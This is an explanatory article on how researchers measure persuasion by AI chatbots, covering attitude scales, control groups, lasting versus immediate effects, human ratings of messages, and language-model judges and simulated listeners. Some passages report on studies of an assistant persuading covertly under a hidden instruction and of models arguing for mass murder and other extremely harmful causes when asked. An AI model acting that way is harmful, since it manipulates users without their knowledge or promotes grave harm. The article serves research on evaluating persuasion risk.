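# How long persuasion by AI chatbots lasts, and why ratings of single messages mislead

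## What it means to say that a chatbot persuaded someone

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. AI chatbots are conversational programs that run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to reply to whatever a person types. An operator can set a chatbot to persuade people with a few lines of instruction, for instance to argue that rail fares should fall and to keep arguing when the person objects. The survey covers uses from election campaigns and vaccination appeals to shopping assistants and charity fundraising.

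That definition covers the attempt to persuade but not whether it succeeds. "The chatbot persuaded her" can mean that she found the chatbot's case convincing, that she answered a survey question differently ten minutes later, or that she still thought differently months later. Researchers measure these outcomes in different ways, and a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another.

### Attitudes on a scale

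Most of the experiments start with a survey question asking how much a participant agrees with a statement, such as "The government should build more social housing", from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). She then talks with the chatbot and answers the question again. Researchers use her answer as a measure of her attitude, meaning her stance for or against something.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three large British experiments that used this design. Participants answered three items about one political issue, explained their view in their own words, exchanged two to ten turns with a language model (a turn is one message from the participant and the reply to it), and then answered the same three items again. Several items are better than one because a single answer is noisy. Someone whose opinion has not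 changed may click 62 the first time and 68 the second.

Some studies use other scales. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) put a candidate at each end, so that in their American experiment 0 stood for Kamala Harris and 100 for Donald Trump. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied beliefs about what is true in economics, not what is desirable. They scored how strongly participants held a misconception from 0 to 4, with 0 for anyone who switched to the economists' consensus.

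A change in average agreement doesn't show how many people moved or how far each of them did. If the average rises by 10 points, everyone may have moved 10 points, or one person in five may have moved 50 while the rest stayed put. The average also doesn't show how many people crossed from opposition to support. To count them, researchers have to ask people how they would vote or convert the scale into votes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) converted answers about a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, counting support as a yes and every neutral or opposed answer as a no.

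### Random assignment and the control group

A person's answers can change between two surveys for reasons other than persuasion by a chatbot, so subtracting the first answer from the second doesn't measure persuasion alone. People think harder about an issue once a survey has made them write about it. Someone who chose an unusually extreme number the first time will probably choose a milder one the next. Over weeks, people may also change their answers because of the news.

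Random assignment deals with this. A computer decides by lottery which participants meet the persuasive chatbot and which go into a control group that does not. If the groups are large, they start out alike on average, in age and party and also in things nobody thought to ask about, such as stubbornness. Anything that moves both groups equally then cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other:

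effect = mean attitude of the persuaded group − mean attitude of the control group

Suppose both groups begin at 42, and after the conversation the persuaded group is at 54 and the control group is at 44. The persuaded group rose by 12 points, but 2 of those points would have come anyway, so the effect is 10 points. In practice, researchers usually also adjust for each person's starting attitude, which predicts much of their final attitude. This makes the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates. Some uncertainty remains, because a different random assignment would have produced slightly different groups. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100.

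Studies differ in what the control group does, and this affects how to interpret their results. In an experiment on short political texts, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, gave a fifth of participants no message. That is a fair baseline for reading a message but a weaker one for a conversation, because a person who has typed back and forth with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour has not only heard an argument but is also more tired and may have warmed to the chatbot. Many researchers therefore have the control group chat about a neutral topic. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had control participants talk with ChatGPT about something non-political, and Velez and colleagues had theirs chat about autumn. Even then,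 one difference remains, because people who have just heard a chatbot argue for a policy can often guess what the researchers are looking for, and some may answer accordingly.

Lin and colleagues compared people whose chatbot argued for one candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the other, so the resulting figure combines two effects. If one chatbot moves people 3 points up the scale and the other moves people 3 points down, the groups end 6 points apart, which is twice the effect of either conversation. Another common comparison is between a chatbot and a human persuader. Without a control group, it can show which of the two persuaded more, but not whether either persuaded anyone.

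### Percentage points and standard deviations

Researchers who use a 0 to 100 scale report effects in percentage points (pp) and count one point on the scale as one percentage point, so the 10-point effect above is 10 pp. But percentage points also measure changes in votes. When Velez and colleagues convert answers into yes and no, one percentage point means one person in a hundred voting differently, which is not the same as a hundred people each moving one point along a scale. The two kinds of figure are not interchangeable, even when they come from the same participants.

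Scales with five or seven steps need another unit if anyone is to compare them with a scale of a hundred. The usual choice is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary from person to person:

effect in SD = difference between the group means ÷ standard deviation of the answers

If answers on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 10 pp is 0.4 SD. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.25, a difference of half a point is also 0.4 SD. However, the converted result depends on how divided the participants were to begin with. On a bitterly contested issue, where the standard deviation might be 40, the same 10 pp shift is only 0.25 SD.

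In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it tried to move supporters of the policy down the scale and opponents up. These opposite movements would cancel out in a plain average. The researchers therefore flipped the sign where necessary, so that a positive number always means movement toward the chatbot's side.

### A rating, an immediate effect and a delayed effect

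A single-message rating is a score that a person or a language model gives one text for how persuasive it seems. When people give the score, researchers call it perceived persuasiveness, and they can also ask for it after a whole conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) asked participants the same three policy questions before and after they read a message or talked with a chatbot. Later in the survey, the same participants rated on a five-point scale how persuasive the experience had felt.

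The policy questions, compared with a control group's answers, measure the effect on what people think, while the persuasiveness question measures their opinion of the attempt to persuade them. A committed supporter of a policy can give an argument for it the highest rating without changing her view, because she already fully agrees. An opponent can rate the same argument as weak and still become slightly less sure of her position. Noels and colleagues therefore classify such ratings as proxies and distinguish them from changes in belief, attitude or behaviour.

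The immediate effect is the difference in average attitude between the persuaded group and the control group, measured right after the message or conversation. To measure the delayed effect, researchers repeat the questions days, weeks or months later and calculate the difference again. They have to contact both groups, since the control group's views will have drifted in the meantime. The British experiments of 2025 included a follow-up after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues compared only people who had answered both times, because a change in who replied could otherwise be mistaken for a change in attitude. The retained share is the delayed effect divided by the immediate effect in the same people.

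### Two invented chatbots

An example with made-up numbers shows how much these measures can differ. A team tests two chatbots, A and B, on a policy that participants rate 40 out of 100 for support, on average. A separate panel reads one sample message from each chatbot and rates how persuasive it is. The team then randomly assigns participants to talk with A, talk with B or have a neutral chat, and surveys them all again three months later.

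| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's rating of a sample message (0–100) | 78 | 64 | none |
| Mean agreement before | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Mean agreement right after | 47 | 53 | 41 |
| **Immediate effect** | **6 pp** | **12 pp** | |
| Mean agreement three months later | 47 | 45 | 43 |
| **Delayed effect** | **4 pp** | **2 pp** | |

The panel prefers A. Right after the conversation, B has moved people twice as far as A, but three months later A's effect is larger. This could happen if B gives people many figures that impress them at the time but that they soon forget, while A makes one point that they remember.

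The people who talked with A average 47 both times, but the control group has drifted from 41 to 43, so the effect has shrunk from 6 pp to 4 pp. Without the second control measurement, the team would have reported no decay.

In the table, the chatbot with the higher rating is also the one whose effect lasts, but only by coincidence. The two ratings could be swapped without changing any other figure, because the panel members judged texts and never reported a change in their own views.

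### Three meanings of "single-shot"

The term "single-shot" (or "one-shot") causes much confusion in this field because it can refer to a way of scoring, a kind of message or the number of occasions.

Persuasion can mean a score that a judge gives to a single text after reading it. Nobody's attitude has to change, and if the judge is a language model, no person has to be involved.

Noels and colleagues use the word for exposure to a static message, which participants read but can't reply to. In studies of this kind, researchers do measure attitudes. For example, in the experiment on short political texts, a participant in the AI group read one machine-written message about one issue, and the researchers used her later answers to help estimate that message's effect.

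Velez and colleagues use "single-shot" to mean one entire conversation. Their single-shot participants used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then, in the closing survey, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about the policy. The researchers compare this with eight weeks of using an assistant that slipped its arguments into conversations about other things. They would count a ten-turn argument with a chatbot as single-shot, whereas Noels and colleagues would call it multi-turn, which they treat as the opposite. None of the three meanings specifies when researchers measure the effect. They can follow up a static message after a month, or survey people on the last day of eight weeks' use and never again.

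A long conversation also differs from repeated use. More turns in one sitting let the chatbot answer objections and add evidence while it has the person's attention. Over weeks of use, people forget between sessions, hear other opinions, grow used to the assistant or tire of it, and mostly want to talk about something else. Velez and colleagues gave participants four weeks to get used to the assistant before any persuasion began, and then paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week. A hidden instruction allowed the assistant to raise the policy at most once in each conversation, and only where it fitted. The study's two treatments therefore differ in how open the persuasion was as well as in the number of occasions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of repetition.

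### When the later view is the one that counts

Sometimes the immediate effect is what we want to know. In one of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give away part of a £1 bonus straight after a conversation about a charity. Someone who donated has still done so even if they regret it the next day.

For most of the decisions that worry or interest people, though, persuasion has to last. Voters who talk with a chatbot in September cast their ballots in November, after hearing weeks of other people's arguments. Health services need the effect to last even longer. Some of the systems that Noels and colleagues describe write messages to help smokers quit, and a smoker who agrees with a message on Monday has to hold the same view on Friday night and for months afterwards.

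Safety tests raise the same problem. They measure how well a model persuades partly to judge what harm a political campaign or a fraudster could do with it. Velez and colleagues argue that such evaluations should measure how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use, as well as how persuasive it is. Safety tests should also measure how long the change lasts. In the invented example, testers who measured only at the end of the survey would worry about B and not A, though after three months A's effect is twice as large as B's.

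## Ratings of single messages by people

The panel in the invented example gave one message from each chatbot a score out of 100. Health researchers collected such scores long before chatbots existed, usually to decide which of several antismoking advertisements or vaccination appeals to pay for. They call the score perceived message effectiveness. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* contrasts it with actual effectiveness, which covers changes in attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Most of the research on whether perceived effectiveness predicts actual effectiveness concerns messages written by people, but it applies just as well to text from a language model.

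### What researchers ask raters

A typical scale consists of a few statements. In *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages*, participants read a warning and then rated whether it discouraged them from wanting to smoke, made them concerned about the health effects, and made smoking seem unpleasant. These three items came from a scale developed at the University of North Carolina. Participants rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers added up the ratings.

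Those items ask about the rater's own reaction. Others ask her to judge the text or guess how it would affect someone else. The scale in *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, a trial of messages about physical activity, mixes these kinds of items. One item asks whether the material was convincing, another whether inactive people of the reader's age would become more active after reading it, and another whether it would help to convince friends and family.

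Raters don't seem to distinguish sharply between these questions. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a study of 155 students and 100 other adults, found that people judge a message's overall impact separately from its particular qualities, but that a single overall score may cover both.

Researchers can also ask raters to choose between messages. In *Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people*, 147 participants picked the most and the least effective message from a list. Each message's index was the share who picked it as most effective minus the share who picked it as least effective. A warning that smoking causes several cancers ranked first, with an index of 0.285 (29.9% minus 1.4%). A warning about asthma got 0.007 because almost nobody picked it as either. The asthma warning might work nearly as well as the cancer warning,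 but the index would not show it. With only two messages, raters make a pairwise choice by picking the more persuasive one. This spares them from deciding what a 4 out of 5 means, but it only ranks the messages, and both could be useless.

### Ratings against measured change

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. At 0.41, differences in ratings account for about 17% of the differences in attitude (0.41 squared). The figure includes a correction for attenuation, which estimates how strong the relation would be if both measures were free of random error:

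corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the attitude measure)

For instance, if both measures had a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation would have been about 0.33. Dillard and colleagues concluded that ratings are useful for developing campaigns.

Correlations of this kind are calculated across people, but a campaign has to choose between messages. Suppose three people read message A and rate its persuasiveness at 90, 60 and 30, and afterwards their agreement with the policy is 80, 50 and 20. Three others, who started with the same views, read message B, rate it 80, 50 and 20, and end at 90, 60 and 30. Across the six people, the correlation between rating and attitude is 0.92. Yet A's average rating is 10 points higher than B's, while average agreement is 10 points higher among B's readers, so a campaign that went by the ratings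 would pick the less persuasive message.

Across people, ratings of a message can correlate positively with later behavior even when the message has no effect. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting is likely to find an antismoking advertisement convincing, while one who doesn't intend to quit is likely to find it silly. If six months later the first has quit and the second hasn't, the ratings will have predicted who would quit, but only because they reflected how ready each smoker was beforehand.

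In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed studies that compared messages on both their ratings and their measured effects. In 151 pairs, the message with the higher rating was more effective 58% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' rank on ratings and their rank on measured effect was −0.05, effectively zero. Other researchers disputed the implications, often citing correlations across people, and the debate continues.

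Even a respectable correlation across messages would leave plenty of mistakes. If ratings and effects both follow a bell curve, a formula gives the share of random pairs that ratings put in the right order:

share in the right order = ½ + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π

With a correlation of 0.41, that comes to 63%, so a campaign would still pick the worse of two messages more than a third of the time. And campaigns seldom choose between two random messages. They drop the obvious failures early, and the final choice is between messages that everyone likes. Invented figures for six messages show what happens then:

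| Message | Average rating (0–100) | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.0 pp |
| 2 | 40 | 0.0 pp |
| 3 | 70 | 4.0 pp |
| 4 | 72 | 5.0 pp |
| 5 | 75 | 3.5 pp |
| 6 | 78 | 4.5 pp |

The correlation between rating and effectiveness across all six messages is 0.91, and the two messages with the lowest ratings are also the two least effective. Among the other four, the correlation is about zero, and in three of the six possible pairs the message with the higher rating is less effective.

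Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants in the pretests for *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* rated several short messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages in randomized experiments. All four raised people's intentions to follow public health guidelines compared with seeing no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. One did better than the standard message in an early experiment, but not when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later.

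People have trouble guessing which version of a message is more persuasive partly because the versions often differ little in their effect. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* cites an earlier collection of 206 effect sizes, mostly from comparisons of one way of writing a message with another, in which the median effect was a correlation of only 0.11.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help people much when they predict which messages persuade. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) first measured the effects of 172 messages from real campaigns on 21 issues. One message in favour of legalizing cannabis cited a poll in which 66% of Americans agreed. According to Yale University's press release on the study, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages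 persuade* (2024), 23,167 people either read messages on three issues or read none, then gave their opinions on the issues.

Next, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople predicted how well the messages had done. Of the practitioners, 91% said they had been directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople expected larger effects than practitioners did, but once Broockman and colleagues adjusted for that, the practitioners were not meaningfully better. Self-identified issue experts and highly experienced practitioners did no better.

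*Politicizing mask-wearing* reports more favorable results for forecasters. In that study, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages about masks would work compared with a baseline message, separately for Republicans and Democrats. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, though every group overestimated the effects. Seven messages on one topic are much weaker evidence than 172 on 21 issues, so the result weakens the finding about political practitioners but doesn't overturn it.

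### Ratings of text written by AI

Once language models could write passable appeals, researchers studied them with the methods they already had. Noels and colleagues list several such studies in health. Karinshak and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, draft appeals for COVID-19 vaccination, which readers rated as more effective than official messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lim and Schmälzle used the open model Bloom to write tweets about folic acid in pregnancy. In politics, El Baff and colleagues had models rewrite weak arguments to suit liberal or conservative readers, and the new versions got significantly higher ratings than the originals.

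Results like these show that models can write text that people think well of. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* objects that earlier work had not conclusively demonstrated persuasion, because improving people's opinion of a message doesn't necessarily change their attitude toward the issue.

Research on tailored messages suggests that the choice of measure can matter. In a study that Noels and colleagues cover, Simchon and colleagues found that people judged political advertisements matched to their personality to be more persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts measured attitudes instead, and found that tailored messages from GPT-4 were not necessarily more effective than good generic ones. But the two teams also tailored their messages differently, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

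OpenAI tested its models on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The models wrote replies to these posts, and human evaluators rated them for persuasiveness alongside replies from forum members. OpenAI then reported how often a randomly chosen reply from the model outscored a randomly chosen human one.

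The people who had posted the opinions took no part in the evaluation. Forum users award a delta to say that their minds have changed, but the evaluators judged only whether a reply looked as if it might change someone's mind. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability under its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through rules on use and investigations of misuse. Its safety report on o3 and o4-mini, published the same month, covered only the remaining categories and omitted the ChangeMyView comparison.

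In 2024, Anthropic also tested single messages, but it measured readers' views. Durmus and colleagues asked people how strongly they supported a claim about an emerging policy issue, had them read one argument for it, and asked them again. They scored each model by the change in readers' answers. Noels and colleagues report that arguments from Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, were about as persuasive as those written by people.

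Even this design has a weakness. Its control group read arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water. That helps detect careless answers, but not the second thoughts people have about a policy they had never considered before the survey, because people don't have second thoughts about undisputed facts. Still, Anthropic recorded zero persuasion when a reader admired an argument but kept her old opinion. In the ChangeMyView test, an evaluator with the same reaction would have given the argument a high score.

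### Ratings of a conversation partner

Researchers can also collect ratings after a whole conversation from the person the chatbot tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their 2026 experiments and also measured changes in attitude. When they limited the AI to roughly the message length and writing speed of human debaters, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points on scales from 0 to 100. Ratings for feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and for enjoyment by 6.4, while the rating for seeming human rose by 7.5. The AI's measured effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 percentage points.

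The ratings for argument and learning put the two versions in the correct order of persuasiveness, but the human-likeness rating put them in the reverse order. The result is encouraging for ratings, but the task was fairly easy. The unrestricted AI wrote messages more than five times as long and made about three times as many factual claims, so the task was closer to rejecting a weak message than to choosing between two good ones.

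Their donation study shows that ratings reveal little about how persuasion works. Participants talked with an AI or a professional canvasser about giving to Save the Children, then rated their partner on 14 items covering seven ways of encouraging donations. The AI had instructions to use only one of the seven, concrete information about what a donation achieves, but participants rated it higher than the canvassers on all 14 items. The widest gaps were for getting people to plan how they would give (15.0 points) and building up from small commitments (12.6 points). The AI's assigned strategy came third, at 10.3 points.

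Hackenburg and colleagues note that the uniformly higher ratings may partly reflect "a general sense of having been convinced". That seems likely. The ratings matched the money on who had been more persuasive, but they are poor evidence of which technique persuaded people.

Participants also noticed little about accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

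Ratings and measured change also moved together in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. They rated the chatbot 0.31 SD less persuasive than people who saw no warning did, and the conversation corrected their misconceptions by 28% less. But participants answered the question about the misconception again before they rated the chatbot, so some may have been reporting a change they had just noticed in themselves, which a panel reading a sample message can't do.

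### Why a high rating can mislead

Choosing raters from the target audience would solve only part of the problem. The evaluators in the ChangeMyView test did not have to hold the opinions under attack, and several studies have found that nonsmokers rate antismoking messages more highly than smokers do. But researchers who pretest health messages usually do ask members of the target audience, and O'Keefe still found that raters picked the better message little more often than chance. The laypeople in the study by Broockman and colleagues also belonged to the public that political messages are aimed at, and they predicted no better than the professionals.

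The lack of a control group does not affect which of two messages is rated higher, but it makes the size of their effects hard to judge, which is a serious gap in a safety test. No point on a rating scale means "changed nobody's mind", so a message with an average rating of 4 out of 5 might move readers by 5 percentage points or not at all. The forecasters in the mask study had to estimate the size of the effects, and their estimates were too high.

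The complaint that raters reward fluent writing is plausible but harder to prove. Noels and colleagues cite work by Palmer and Spirling, who found that arguments written by language models were generally easier to read than human ones and more positive in tone. If smooth prose raises ratings more than it changes minds, then every comparison of ratings between AI and people is biased toward the AI. Testing this would require presenting the same case in better and worse prose and measuring both ratings and attitudes. The restricted AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues does not provide this test, because the restriction cut the content as well as the length. Those experiments do show that ratings for learning rise with the amount of information, whether or not it is true.

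A panel that reads one message also misses most of what a chatbot does. Without restrictions, the AI in those experiments made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation of six or seven turns, so someone who rates a single reply sees only about six of them. She also doesn't see how the chatbot answers objections, because she hasn't raised any.

Finally, a rating records a person's reaction at the time of reading. In the donation study, the AI led on every item and raised more money on the day, but when the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on giving. The money raised on the day was a measured effect, yet it was no better than the ratings as a guide to what people would give months later.

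### A cheap first filter

Part of the case for ratings rests on how people form judgments. In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, Dillard, Shen and Vail analysed two surveys about fear appeals, with 202 and 204 participants. The data were more consistent with perceived effectiveness leading to persuasion than with the reverse. If so, ratings measure a step towards persuasion. However, this concerns what happens within a person and doesn't solve the problem of ranking messages.

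The practical case for ratings is stronger, because they need fewer people. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, estimate that the average vaccination message has an effect of about 0.10 SD, and that the spread between messages is 40% of that. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average message would move people by 2.5 points, and messages would typically differ by about 1 point. Each message needs about 5,000 readers for a 1-point difference to be twice its standard error. If average ratings of the same messages differ by 5 points, with the same standard deviation, about 200 ratings per message are enough, and one person can rate many messages.

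This makes a large difference when the writer is a language model, which can produce fifty versions of an appeal in a few minutes. At the $0.75 per respondent that Tappin and Hewitt assume, an experiment with 5,000 readers for each version would cost $187,500. The real pandemic campaigns they used as a benchmark had an average budget of $105,000. At the same price per person, a thousand raters who each scored ten versions would cost $750. The raters probably couldn't find the best of the fifty, but they could throw out the confusing, insulting or dull ones.

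A campaign can then run an experiment on the few remaining messages. Tappin and Hewitt work through an example with two messages and 900 respondents, which costs $2,675 including production. That is far too few people to be sure which message is better. But on their estimates, and if effects and chance errors follow a bell curve, choosing the message that did better would be right about 72% of the time, compared with 58% for the ratings in O'Keefe's review. A message that does better in the survey may still not do better in the campaign. Tappin and Hewitt's best guess for the correlation between a message's effects in a survey and in the field is 0.5, and they stress that the evidence for this is thin.

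## Scores given by language models and simulated listeners

Scoring messages with a language model costs even less than using a panel of human raters. A model can score fifty drafts of an appeal in a few minutes or hold hundreds of practice conversations overnight. It can also replace people in tests that would be unethical with real participants, such as tests of arguments for joining a terrorist group. Researchers have therefore built many persuasion tests that use no human listeners.

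### A model as judge, a model as listener

In one kind of test, a language model acts as the judge in place of a panel of human raters. Researchers give it a message or a whole transcript, tell it what to look for, and ask it to score the text or pick the more persuasive of two. They repeat this with many texts and average the scores for each chatbot.

In the other kind, a language model plays the listener. Researchers assign it a temperament, some political views and a starting opinion of, say, 30 out of 100. The chatbot under test argues with this simulated listener, which replies in character and then reports its opinion again. If it now reports 55, the researchers record a shift of 25 points. They can also add a control group by having other simulated listeners chat about something neutral. But the 55 is a model's prediction of what such a person would say, not a measurement of a real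 person's opinion.

How accurate these scores need to be depends on how they are used. A campaign choosing among several drafts only needs the scores to rank them correctly, while someone testing whether a chatbot is dangerous also needs them to predict the size of the effect.

### Ψ-Bench and the first k turns

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. This benchmark, a fixed set of 690 tasks for comparing models, includes debating opinions from ChangeMyView, counselling someone in distress and asking for an everyday favour. The language model DeepSeek-v3.2 plays the listener, following a written profile that the persuader can't see. The same model also reads the transcript and scores the quality of the conversation, how well the persuader tailored its replies, and persuasive effect, all on nine-point scales.

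In the main test, ten models each had three rounds to persuade the listener. In the debates, most scored close to 8 for quality, but effect scores ranged from 3.51 for the small model Qwen3-8B to 6.12 for GPT-5.1.

Han and colleagues then had five models debate for six turns each. The judge scored the first turn alone, then the first two turns together, and so on up to all six, which gave each model six scores. The stronger models' scores kept rising in the longer dialogues, while the weaker ones levelled off earlier. Smaller models sometimes repeated themselves, which lowered their scores for quality and tailoring but not always for effect.

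The score in such a curve may rise because the listener is changing its mind or because the persuader's case looks fuller. Each transcript contains all the earlier ones, so by the sixth turn the judge is reading about six times as much argument as at the first, plus every concession the listener has made so far. Without a control conversation, we can't tell how much the score would have risen anyway.

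Han and colleagues checked the judge against real ChangeMyView dialogues. When one dialogue had earned a delta and another hadn't, the judge gave the successful one the higher score 96% of the time (guessing would give 50%). They then replaced the original poster's last message with one written by the simulated listener, and the figure fell to 66.9%, or 60.5% if the listener had no profile to follow. The likely reason is that a poster's last message often reveals whether the argument worked. A simulated listener is much worse at predicting a change of mind than a judge is at recognising one that someone has put into words.

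They also had five people hold 50 conversations with one persuader, and ran the same conversations with simulated listeners based on those people's profiles. The average effect scores were close, at 4.94 with people and 4.77 with simulations, and the two sets correlated at about 0.45. However, the judge produced both sets of scores, so the comparison can't show whether either set matched a change in the participants' own views.

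In the benchmark, letting the persuader see the listener's profile raised effect scores by 18% on average. This result looks doubtful beside the 2025 British experiments with people, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information added only 0.43 percentage points on average. The simulated listener follows its profile, so a persuader that has read the profile already knows roughly how the listener will respond.

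### Counting attempts

A model judge is more reliable when the question is about the text itself. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a chatbot tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. The researchers instruct the model under test to argue for a claim. GPT-4o plays a person who rejects the claim, and also labels each of the tested model's messages as an attempt to persuade or not. The 600 topics range from harmless facts to mass murder. On 100 extremely harmful topics, GPT-4o as persuader made an attempt 59 times, although it refused every time the researchers asked for help with the acts themselves. In a later update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

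Three researchers labelled a sample of the messages by hand, and the model's labels matched their majority verdict 84% of the time. The model was much less accurate at judging fine degrees of persuasion. Kowal and colleagues told models to argue at a set intensity and asked the evaluator to identify it. For messages by GPT-4o, its accuracy fell from 86% on the coarsest scale to 2% on a scale with 100 steps. An exact match is hard to achieve on a 100-step scale, but the evaluator also tended to repeat certain numbers, such as 85, whatever the true intensity. A gap of a few points between two chatbots on such a scale may mean very little.

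### Do automated scores match what people do?

Any claim that an automated score is accurate needs to specify what the score accurately measures. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persuasion Index* that persuasion datasets define success in different ways, from choosing the more convincing of two texts to measuring attitudes before and after a persuasion attempt.

Model judges predict fairly well which text people will find more convincing. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model chose the same argument as the majority of human annotators 72% of the time, while two individual annotators agreed only 56% of the time. Part of that gap arises because a majority's choice varies less by chance than one person's. More importantly, the majority's choice is still a rating, so a judge that matched human raters perfectly would be no better than they are at picking the more effective message.

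Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a tougher standard. They collected 3,016 pairs of ChangeMyView replies to the same post, one of which had earned a delta and one of which had not. Eight models read each reply separately, playing the person who had written the post, and said whether it changed "their" view. GPT-5.5 did best and was still wrong 41% of the time, when a coin would be wrong half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses how far agreement exceeds chance:

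kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For GPT-5.5, that is (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.178, where 1 would be perfect. The lowest of the eight scored 0.079.

The models also erred in opposite directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite mostly accepted arguments that had failed with the real poster, while GLM-4.7 mostly rejected arguments that had worked. Two teams using these models as listeners could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how easily people change their minds. Averaging several models would probably not help much, because the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people. For example, people were more often persuaded by replies that added new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The deltas are imperfect evidence, since the poster may not have read a reply that lacks one, but that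 is unlikely to explain errors this frequent.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked real people for their view after every message from GPT-5. About half hardly moved. The rest moved a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back, unlike the steady rise of the strong models on Ψ-Bench. Simulated listeners with an ordinary prompt did not reproduce these changes in people's views. Moore and colleagues got more lifelike conversations from a simulated listener that explicitly tracks several related beliefs and updates them after each message. However, the lifelikeness scores came from another language model, which gave this listener 81 out of 100, the ordinary kind 65 and real people 80.

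In their experiments, changing the simulated listener changed the ranking of the persuaders, which is the most troubling result for benchmarks. A deliberately naive persuader made gains with the ordinary listener but not with the one that tracked its own beliefs. A ranking based on one simulated listener may therefore reflect the listener as much as the chatbots.

Simulated participants in survey experiments have a better record. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans who had seen the materials from 70 real experiments. They then calculated each effect by comparing the simulated groups, as they would with people. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters. The published version, *Large language models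 can predict results social science experiments*, reports that the correlation stayed high for studies that had not appeared when GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy did not come only from memorized results.

Predictions can correlate strongly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages move people by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is double the real effect. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says GPT-4's predictions are around twice the real effects.

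The correlation of 0.85 also covers experiments on many subjects, and telling a strong intervention on one subject from a weak one on another is easier than choosing between two good drafts. In 15 megastudies, which test many interventions side by side, the correlations were lower, about the same as those of pooled expert forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that correlations were also low for field experiments.

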